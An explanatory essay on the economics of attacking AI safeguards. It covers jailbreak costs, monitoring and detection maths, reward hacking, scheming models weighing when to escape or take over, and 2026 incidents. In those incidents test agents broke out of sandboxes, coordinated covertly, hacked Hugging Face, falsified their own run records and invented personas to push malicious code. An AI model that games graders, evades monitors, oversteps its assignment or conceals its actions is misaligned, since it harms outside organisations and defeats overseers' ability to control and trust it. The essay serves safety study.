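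Having a model think longer to resist attacks is similar to slowing down a website's password hashes. In both cases, the defender uses a little more computation on every request, including honest ones, to make attacks harder. A slower hash increases the computation a thief needs by a known factor, but nobody has an equivalent formula for how much harder a model is to attack when it thinks longer.

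*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found similar gains from longer reasoning in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When an attacker could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the model less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance because their developers trained them on attacks. Developers therefore can't replace that training with longer reasoning.

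*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures jailbreaks by the computing they take. It finds that larger models take more computing to attack, partly because each query does, but that their resistance doesn't improve to match. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses data from Howe and colleagues to estimate how much adversarial training it takes to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% and keep it there. Larger models needed less adversarial training as a share of their pretraining compute, which favours the defender. However, the attack had a fixed strength, so the result doesn't show what happens when the attacker also uses more computing. When the training used a weaker attack than the test did, no model reached the target.

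### Automated attackers and the developers' reply

The jailbreak tests measure hours of human work, and an attacker who can automate the search may need very few. Anthropic reported that government testers from the United States and Britain, whom it had given access to its safeguards, built a system that kept refining a weak jailbreak until it became universal. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Seven hours of an expert's time is a poor guide to what such a program costs to run. Building the program is another fixed cost, which the builder can spread over every model he attacks.

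Developers reply that these tests leave out much of the difficulty a real attacker would face. In the 2025 demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged for the whole week. It says that on a real product it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if it found a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise describes interventions that become stronger as the evidence of misuse gets stronger.

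An automated attacker relies on making thousands of attempts, but each one gives the developer a chance to notice and ban the account. Suppose a search for a jailbreak sets off the developer's filters 10,000 times, and the developer closes an account after 50 alarms. The attacker then needs 200 accounts. If each costs $20 to set up, the bans add $4,000 to the cost of the jailbreak, and more if the developer can link the accounts and close them together. But bans only affect searches run on the developer's own model. An attacker who can practise on a similar open-weight model sets off no alarms until he tries the jailbreak on the target, though a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another.

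Fixing a jailbreak limits how long attackers can use it, just as patching does for an exploit. How much this helps depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If he needs 50, and each one carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and fixes the jailbreak, he will get all 50 only about 8% of the time. If the chance is 1%, he will get them all about 61% of the time, and he keeps the answers even if the developer fixes the jailbreak later.

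AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, and AISI suggests governments and companies use that time to prepare.

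## What changes when the attacker is the model itself?

A model that looks for holes doesn't bear the expense of its search, so defences that only make the search long or expensive are much less effective against it. Detection can still work very well, depending on the model's goal and what its developer does after the first alarm. While a jailbreaker attacks a model from outside, here the model looks for holes in what developers build around it: the graders that score it in training, the tests of whether it is fit for release, and the sandboxes and monitors that confine it.

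### Three kinds of exploiter

Some exploitation needs no intent. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and rewards each one that passes a set of tests. The model tries many programs, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If one program recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, training reinforces that trick too. This is reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the adversary in such cases may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score.

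A model may also break the rules to finish a task. A model asked to repair a program might find the bug too hard to fix and switch off the test that reveals it. Once the task counts as finished, the model has no further use for the disabled test. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The description is based on one researcher's experience rather than a measurement.

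The exploiter that worries safety researchers most is a model with a hidden goal of its own. It would behave well in training because it expects developers to change that goal if they discover it, a strategy researchers call scheming. Such a model would leave most holes alone and use one only when it expected to gain more than it risked.

A single incident may not show which of these a developer is dealing with. A model that switches off a test may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, trying to finish its work, or removing a check that stands in the way of something else. The difference matters a great deal for deterrence, because a threat can't deter a training process, which doesn't weigh risks. If the developer adds a penalty for cheating, the penalty becomes part of the score, and training then favours whatever avoids it, including honest work and any cheating that the detector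 misses.

### The developer pays for the search

In the attacker's calculation, n(sv − m − d) > F, the attacker bears both the fixed cost F and the marginal cost m. But a model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer pays for the chips and electricity. From the model's side, F and m nearly vanish, and the inequality shrinks to

sv > d

The attack pays if the chance of success times the value of succeeding exceeds the expected penalty.

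Suppose an exploit is worth $5,000 and takes $20,000 of computing to find. A thief would leave it alone. A model that values the result as much as the thief values $5,000 doesn't have the same reason to stop, because someone else pays for the computing. If the developer adds a mitigation that doubles the search to $40,000, the thief has even less reason to try, but the model isn't deterred by the increase because it still doesn't pay.

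Some limits on the attacker remain. A model has a limited number of steps in which to finish a task, and any step it spends looking for a hole is one it can't spend on the task. Developers can also cut the search off. When Heelan gave his agents harder targets, they kept finding exploits as he spent more, until "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models". He controlled that budget, so he could have stopped the search at any point. But this kind of limit caps all of the model's work, so it stops honest work at the same point as cheating, and developers want models that can work for longer.

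When developers train a model, they unintentionally fund a search for flaws in their own grader, and finding one may not take much searching. Gleave and his colleagues trained an adversary to play against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. An adversary that started from random play was winning decisively against a version that KataGo's makers hadn't hardened after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, and against the hardened version after 6%.

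Looking further ahead before each move is another possible defense for KataGo, and examining just 32 positions was enough to stop an early adversary. But a later adversary still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions, though about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Gleave acknowledges that results in Go may not hold elsewhere. He chose the game because Go programs are designed to resist an opponent, so he expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

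Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) explains mathematically why searching turns up such rare failures. A random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of a million such numbers almost certainly exceeds 4. If the numbers are the scores a grader gives a model's answers, and only a flaw in the grader can produce a score above 4, then the highest-scoring of a million answers almost certainly exploits the flaw.

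Another of Garrabrant's examples shows how strong selection magnifies a small error in the target. If you draw ten numbers between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, it will be close to 0 or close to 1, with about equal chances. Much the same happens if the target is 0.501. With a huge number of draws, however, some lie almost exactly at each end, so the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. A grader that is off by 0.002 therefore does no noticeable harm when the search is weak, but gives the opposite of the right answer when the search is strong. Garrabrant stresses that any optimisation will do this, even without an adversary.

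The same holds for repeated attempts at a single vulnerability. Suppose each try has a one-in-a-million chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a million tries works is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and with three million tries it rises to 95%. A person who needs a minute for each try would need more than eight years of full-time work to make a million. A thousand copies of a model working at the same speed would take 17 hours, even if none of them were better at the job than the person.

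### What else the model could do

Attackers who want money often turn to something easier when a target becomes difficult. Whether a model does the same depends on how good its alternatives are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money if she must spend it on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how much she values keeping her job. If she likes the job and it pays well, she may not steal even if the theft would probably succeed.

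An AI model that can "go rogue", in Carlsmith's phrase, faces the same kind of choice. Let u be the value to the model of its best permitted option. It then has reason to attack only if

sv − d > u

A model trying to finish a task can do the work, which is permitted, or cheat. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to it, cheating works 95% of the time, and the expected penalty for cheating is 0.1. Cheating is then worth 0.85. If the model had a 90% chance of finishing the task honestly, it would have no reason to cheat. If the task were harder and that chance were only 20%, cheating would be a much better choice. This fits Redwood's observation that the problem appears mostly on difficult tasks, although real models may not calculate this way. The example also suggests that developers can reduce cheating by giving some credit for admitting failure, without making any hole harder to exploit.

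Training rewards behaviour according to its score, whether or not the behaviour is permitted. If honest programs score as well as cheating ones and are easier to find, cheating may never come up during training. But on hard tasks, where honest programs rarely pass, a cheating program may be the first to earn a reward.

Instead of attacking, a model with a hidden goal can keep behaving well and hope for a better opportunity, or perhaps bargain. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) imagines a misaligned model that finds several vulnerabilities in its developer's data centre and uses none of them, because none leads far enough to justify the risk of getting caught. The story is hypothetical, but it shows why even a model with a hidden goal might not exploit every vulnerability it found. Redwood thinks a model with less than a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control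 might accept payment for revealing that it is misaligned, if it believed the developer would pay.

### What a failed attempt costs

A million free tries are worth much less if somebody is watching. Suppose each failed try has a chance q of being noticed, and that the search ends as soon as the developer notices one. On any try, the model may succeed, with probability p, or fail and get caught, with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and tries again. Since only success or detection ends the search, the model's chance of eventually succeeding is

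p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at one in a million and q at 1%, that is about 1 in 10,000. The search lasts only 100 tries on average, so it hardly matters how many more the model could have made for free. These are the results for other values of q, if the model never runs out of computing time:

| Chance of noticing a failure | Average number of tries | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | Certain |
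| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

A monitor that catches only one failed attempt in 100 protects the system far better than a mitigation that makes the search 100 times as long, when the model loses nothing by searching longer. But the failed attempts have to happen where the monitor can detect them. A model that can practise on a private copy of the grader or the sandbox searches offline, where q, the probability of catching a failed attempt, is 0.

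The calculation also assumes there is only one search. Developers run many copies of a model, and catching one may not stop the others. If each copy searches separately and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, a thousand copies have about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and 10,000 copies have a 63% chance. Those 10,000 searches total about a million tries, the same number that gives a 63% chance with no monitor. So if detection stops only the copy it catches, the developer gets about 10,000 alarms, but the attack takes no more tries than it would without a monitor.

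If the first alarm stops every copy, their combined chance of success stays at 1 in 10,000, however many there are. In practice, someone has to read the alarm, believe it and act. If a thousand copies each make another 100 tries in the meantime, the chance rises to almost 10%. Schechter and Smith's parallel thief also relied on finishing before anyone could respond.

A developer can accidentally start a new search for flaws in a test. Gleave expects companies to be reluctant to abandon an expensive model over one failed check. They are more likely to adjust its training and test it again, which gives the model another chance to find a flaw. If it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding one in each round, its chance over 20 rounds is about 1 in 500, and higher if training has taught it anything about the test.

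All of these figures are calculated as if the tries were independent, which they rarely are. Suppose 99 systems in 100 have no hole the model can find, and the hundredth has one that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding on each try. Averaged over the systems, the chance per try is still one in a million. But a million unwatched tries against a randomly chosen system now have only a 1% chance of producing at least one success, instead of 63%, because in most systems the model can never succeed. Copies of one model may also keep trying the same things, so a thousand copies may amount to far fewer than a thousand separate searches.

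Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. Some failures reveal information that improves the next try, so p may rise during a search. There may also be methods that the monitor never detects. Suppose these make up 1% of the methods a model might use, and each search sticks to one method. A model that happens to choose an undetectable method can make its million tries without being noticed and has a 63% chance of succeeding. That alone gives it an overall chance of 0.63%, which is 63 times the 1 in 10,000. The monitor still notices about 1% of failures on average, so a developer who measured only that average would not see the difference.

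A training process may lose nothing when one of its attempts is caught cheating. A grader that detects the cheat gives that attempt a low score, and training continues with the next one. The search for cheats ends only if the developer stops the run and repairs the grader.

A model with a hidden goal has the most to lose from detection, and *Scheming AIs* (2023), an earlier report by Carlsmith, describes how this could hold it back. A capable model can probably notice easily that scheming might benefit it. It would have much more trouble being sure that the right moment had come to escape or seize power, especially if developers constantly test and audit their models and the plan needs help from other AI systems. A failed attempt could also hurt other scheming models, since catching one would help researchers study the problem and persuade others to take it seriously.

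That restraint disappears if success becomes easy. Carlsmith argues that a model that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failing. If it has many ways to succeed, it can also choose one that involves nothing it is averse to doing. In the inequality, s is then close to 1 and d close to 0, so the model has reason to attack if it values the result even slightly more than its best permitted option.

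### Patience and replacement

A human attacker can keep an exploit for years and wait for the right target. A model with a hidden goal might wait too, but its developer may retrain or retire it before it acts. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model must weigh the risk of acting too early to succeed against the risk of waiting until it can no longer act.

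According to *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* (2026), the median model from OpenAI or Anthropic has stayed in public use for about a year and a half, and the companies have recently been retiring models much faster. They use most internal test versions for an even shorter time. If half of all models are gone after 18 months, a model should wait that long to attack only if it expects waiting to at least double its chance of success.

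It is not obvious why the chance would double. A finished model's abilities are mostly fixed, so its chance improves only if it gets more access, better information or a less watchful developer. A model still in training does become more capable, but the same training may change its goal, which the model could consider as bad as retirement. The essay calls this change "goal decay" and suggests that the model would weigh it against how fast its chance was improving.

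A deadline also makes careful searching less useful. Suppose the model can cut q from 1% to 0.01% by trying only when the monitors are distracted. With unlimited time, that would raise its chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. But if such a moment comes once a day and the model has 18 months, it gets at most about 550 tries, and its chance of success is about 1 in 1,900.

A model would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to pursue the same goal. Redwood Research doubts that most early schemers could count on this. Two misaligned models may well end up with different goals, particularly if the developer changes the training data between them. A model could try to shape its successor's goal, but it would have to do so secretly, and the developer, despite its advantages, had already failed to give its own model the intended goal. Redwood takes this uncertainty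 as a reason to expect that such a model would be open to a deal, but it is equally a reason to fear that the model would gamble on an early attack.

Keeping retired models' weights might weaken that motive. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* responds to people who worried that OpenAI had taught future models a dangerous lesson by switching off one that took part in an attack on another company. They feared that a model facing shutdown for misbehavior would have nothing to lose by rebelling, like someone who is late in a place where lateness and treason are both punished by death. The post answers that companies soon retire well-behaved models too, and that OpenAI had kept the weights. A model whose weights survive may still see its goals served one day if nobody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence in the meantime, though this reassures only a model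 whose goals future people would be willing to serve.

Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* raised two further objections. One was that a model weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try trade, persuasion or a claim to legal rights before it tried to take over. The other was that early models may not decide rationally when to attack, so some would attack too soon and others would wait too long. Either way, the essay's main conclusion is mildly encouraging for defenders, because the first serious attempt may come from a weaker model than they expect and be easier to defeat. Defenders could also learn from a hurried attempt, which they would not get from a model that waited successfully.

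None of this applies to a training process, which can't wait. A model that cheats to finish a task always has to use a hole before the task ends, because the hole is no longer useful after that.

### Can the losses be contained?

Cost-based security tolerates some successful attacks, so it works only if the defender can survive them. Gleave applies a similar standard to AI systems. He would consider their exploitability solved even if attackers could permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in every trade. He would also accept attackers temporarily diverting most of a system's resources, if the harm was not permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of exploits.

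Most cheating on assigned tasks probably meets that standard. A program that passes its tests without working will usually fail in use, and someone can then rewrite it. The loss is larger when the grader was part of training, because the model carries the learned habit into every copy and every later task, but the developer can still retrain or replace it.

Carlsmith distinguishes between local and global vulnerability. In his example of a local one, a model could manipulate its own training to preserve its values, but could not escape or take over. In a global one, a failure has a real chance of permanently ending humanity's control. A bank can accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing one customer's money, since it can refund the customer and block the method. A permanent loss of control could not be reversed, and the risk recurs with each new model. Running many copies of a model increases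 the danger, because copies with the same weights probably share the same misalignment. A developer can't assume that most of them would resist or report a plan that one of them had started.

People disagree about how close this situation is. Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent model might not be able to take over on its own, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already be in use, some of them guarding against it. But he also thinks that relying on those systems would leave people exposed if several of them went rogue, together or separately. He expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

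### Do patches teach the defender or the attacker?

A software patch makes every attacker who relied on the hole pay for a new exploit. A developer can also patch a model's environment, but the model can search for another exploit at no cost to itself, as it did before. Suppose a developer finds that a model passes tests by editing the test file, and forbids this. If the model is still looking for a way to make the tests pass, it may edit the settings that control which tests run.

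Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* defines it, an AI that runs into a restriction will often choose a strategy as close as possible to the forbidden one, and perhaps just as dangerous. This happens because whatever made the forbidden strategy score highly is usually true of similar strategies too. A developer could list and forbid all of them in a game as small as noughts and crosses, but nobody can do that on a real computer. The criminals who attacked Internet Explorer with a rearranged version of their old exploit had also found a nearest unblocked strategy.

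Developers can do better by correcting the grader itself. In many training schemes, one AI system, which Gleave calls a helper, grades another. If the helper keeps learning during training, people can show it the cheats it missed. Gleave considers this a major advantage for the defender, as long as people notice the cheats in time and aren't fooled themselves. Even helpers updated this way have given high scores to gibberish, so developers also penalise a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. People make mistakes as well. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to satisfy its human judges by appearing to grasp an object without touching it.

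Correcting a model can also teach it to evade the corrector. Gleave cites an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers to resist small changes to a picture. The classifiers appeared robust because the usual attacks failed, but attacks developed on a different classifier still worked. The training had hidden the weakness from the test without removing it. A developer who trains a model against a lie detector or a tool for reading its internal workings risks the same result.

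For this reason, Gleave judges a method largely by whether it rewards the model for fooling its helper. He rates the risk of exploitation as high when a helper's approval is the training signal, and as low to medium when the model only imitates human examples or when the helper audits the finished model. An auditing helper is safer because the model can't practise fooling it and may not know what it will check. It becomes less safe each time the developer uses the audit results to adjust training.

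In 2023, Gleave gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers would have to align very powerful systems using helpers that those systems could exploit.

### Omnipotent adversaries and real ones

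In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky proposes a test that doesn't require estimating what a model can exploit. He asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be catastrophic, he says, the design has a bug, even if the AI is unlikely ever to have such power. He compares such a design to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, NASA engineers would conclude that something more general was wrong with the program and fix it.

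By this standard, a model that looks for a way round its security is already faulty, even if its developers are sure that the search will find nothing. They have set up computing power to work against them when they could have used it for something else. Yudkowsky would still put the computer in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case a model that shouldn't want to contact the outside world tried to anyway. But he regards such precautions as a second line of defence, behind a design that stays safe even if they all fail. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also borrows computer security's habit of looking for ways a system could fail, but its first aim is to build an AI that is not an adversary.

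Schechter assumed that people, rather than omnipotent adversaries, break into systems. A model is not omnipotent either. In the calculation above, a fairly poor monitor cut the chance of success to 1 in 10,000 for a model with unlimited free tries. A developer who planned only for an all-powerful attacker would have no reason to install that monitor.

Schechter could measure an attacker's cost because the people he paid to test a system resembled the people who might attack it. An AI developer can test how well its defences hold against its current model, but the result may not apply to the next model, and a model with a hidden goal could deliberately do badly on the test. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can confidently set an upper limit on what an advanced AI can do or how quickly it can do it. If he is right, a developer can't know how long its test results will remain valid.

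His own test is even harder to run. Nobody can give a model unlimited power to test it, and developers can't read a trained model's goals from its weights the way an engineer reads a program. Reasoning about the training isn't very reassuring either, since a developer who rewards a model for a helper's approval has already set up a search for the helper's flaws. Garrabrant, who shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, wants people to understand AI systems as thoroughly as they understand steam engines or rockets, but he doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe.

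Carlsmith thinks the debate has focused too much on two extremes: models that people could trust with any amount of power, and defences that would hold whatever the model wanted. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither has to work perfectly. He expects a similar mixture to be useful with AI models, especially those that are not yet superintelligent. Worse consequences for failure would deter a model that was only slightly tempted, while better training would reduce the temptation. The mixture becomes much less reliable once a model can expect to succeed easily, because the consequences of failure no longer affect its choice and only its motives hold it back.

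## How have AI models behaved when they met exploitable systems?

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI models under test attacked real computer systems. Some spent days looking for security holes, using computing that somebody else paid for. The investigators in each case concluded that the models were trying to finish a task or score well on it, and none reported a hidden goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

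The largest incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to exploit a given vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Nearly all the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

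A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But many had tasks they could not do, and while looking for another way to finish, some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

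Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. They found that about 700 agents had gone on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

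Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right one without exploiting anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a second check, an AI grader that would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI had not installed that check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks, even on a task nobody had solved. A model that did this every time would have scored 100%, although no model has solved more than 78% of the tasks without cheating. The measured ability of such a model depends heavily on whether the tester counts cheating as success.

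Instead, the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Hundreds of them worked on swapping the target programs for easier ones, falsifying the records of their own runs or interfering with the grader. They turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a security flaw in the company's own systems. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first of those servers to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

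OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's own figure of 93% supports METR's reading, because an agent can't steal a solution that doesn't exist.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether the agents knew what they were doing. Fortune (2026) concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. The agents' written reasoning contradicts that conclusion. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents on the board.

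### What the agents had to lose

The agents paid nothing for their computing, but each had a limited budget and a task it could fail. At least one agent weighed that risk explicitly. It had proposed an experiment to reveal how the grader worked, which could ruin the task of whichever agent ran it. When its own turn came, it estimated an over 10% chance of ruining its task and an under 5% chance that the experiment would help, and it dropped the experiment.

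Agents with less to lose took more risks. Organisers on the board looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that expected the grader to fail them anyway because they had already seen a flag. The organisers pressed these agents to run experiments that could end the agents' own runs. A number of them agreed, and some crashed while providing information that the others could use. For such an agent, both d and u are small in the inequality sv − d > u. Penalising agents one at a time is therefore a weak deterrent for a group that shares its results, because the group can give the dangerous work to members with little to lose.

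Expecting a check did deter the agents from simply handing in the flags they had computed, but it also gave them a new target, the account of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with that account, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it in tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic grader and did not mention fooling people.

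Two events ended most of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face then locked out the rest on 13 July, which closed off one line of attack but did not end the search. Some of the remaining agents decided to wait until their access came back, and one posted a notice that a credential had stopped working.

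The agents were persistent, but they used each hole as soon as they could, unlike a spy who saves an exploit for years. One would expect this when a task has a deadline. OpenAI also found that the more reasoning it allowed agents, the more likely they were to join the message board. A developer who uses more computing for hard tasks may therefore see more of this behaviour.

### Weeks of warnings

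The attack surprised OpenAI even though its staff had seen parts of the pattern before. It had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", in the words of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the package store, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both at about the end of this period |
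| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew of and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the evaluation and realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

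The repair in early July hardly slowed the agents. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight and soon had a new message board. OpenAI had wiped the old messages, but it had trained the research model while the first board existed, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels like this one. The patch closed the hole but didn't remove the agents' tendency to use such channels, much as Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" would predict.

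Even a poor monitor can make a search almost hopeless if the first alarm ends it. In this case, people noticed the agents in May and again in June, but the search continued. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be right, but in June staff had already linked an alert to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

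The events of 19 July also show that a second attacker may need little effort. Agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control without repeating the search. Switching off a model therefore doesn't stop other models from using its exploits if they can find what it left behind.

### Tests with an open connection

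Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. It ran seven models on the networks a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

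Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). But AISI says that most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if it started afresh.

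In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. Exposure set it back little, because it could invent another person with almost no effort.

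The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because of alert people rather than any technical barrier.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its assignment. But some agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Giving agents a good way to succeed honestly therefore won't always prevent cheating.

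Anthropic's three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July, also took place in a test environment run by an outside organisation. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Somebody had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Their instructions, however, said that the systems were simulated and that there was no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

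Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames the set-up, but also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, since they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, since they were willing to do harm for a narrow task. Anthropic is still working out how much the models understood, and AISI is similarly unsure when its agent realised that it was dealing with real people. This matters for deterrence because a model that takes a real company for a simulation has no reason to weigh the harm it might do or any penalty for it.

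Those models also don't seem to have faced any consequences from detection at the time. Anthropic began the investigation only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

### Where the habit came from

In all these incidents, the agents broke rules to finish a task. OpenAI's review suggests that the research model learned to do this during training, though nobody intended it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it read the original, copied the library and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

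Anthropic tested the connection by deliberately training a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models had cheated on, or could have. It then put the model into simulations that drew on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

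The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause much worse behaviour elsewhere. However, another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the actions had no real effects. Anthropic had also given the model only flawed tasks. When the company reviewed its normal training that spring, it flagged just over 10% of the tasks for problems of any kind, some of them unrelated to cheating. The experiment doesn't show how much flawed training it takes to produce an attack like the one in July.

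Evidence about hidden goals comes mainly from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Mythos Preview in April. The model sometimes misbehaved, such as by giving itself more access when something blocked its way. Anthropic found that this behavior served the assigned tasks and saw no sign of a coherent hidden goal. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

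The argument rests partly on earlier models, which Anthropic thinks were too poor at keeping secrets to pursue a hidden goal through so much use without giving themselves away. Since none had done so, and Anthropic had developed Mythos Preview in a similar way, it considered a hidden goal unlikely there too. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and the model that misbehaved most in AISI's tests was the later Mythos 5.

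### Missing cases

People investigated these incidents because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often models behave this way. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents in July, the 1,200 on the message board made up 6% of them, and if it launched more, the share was smaller. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. But those agents were already looking for a way round their tasks when they found the board, so their behavior is weak evidence of how the other agents would have acted.

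The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, and that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. These logs would be even more useful if they also counted the runs in which a model could have misbehaved but didn't.

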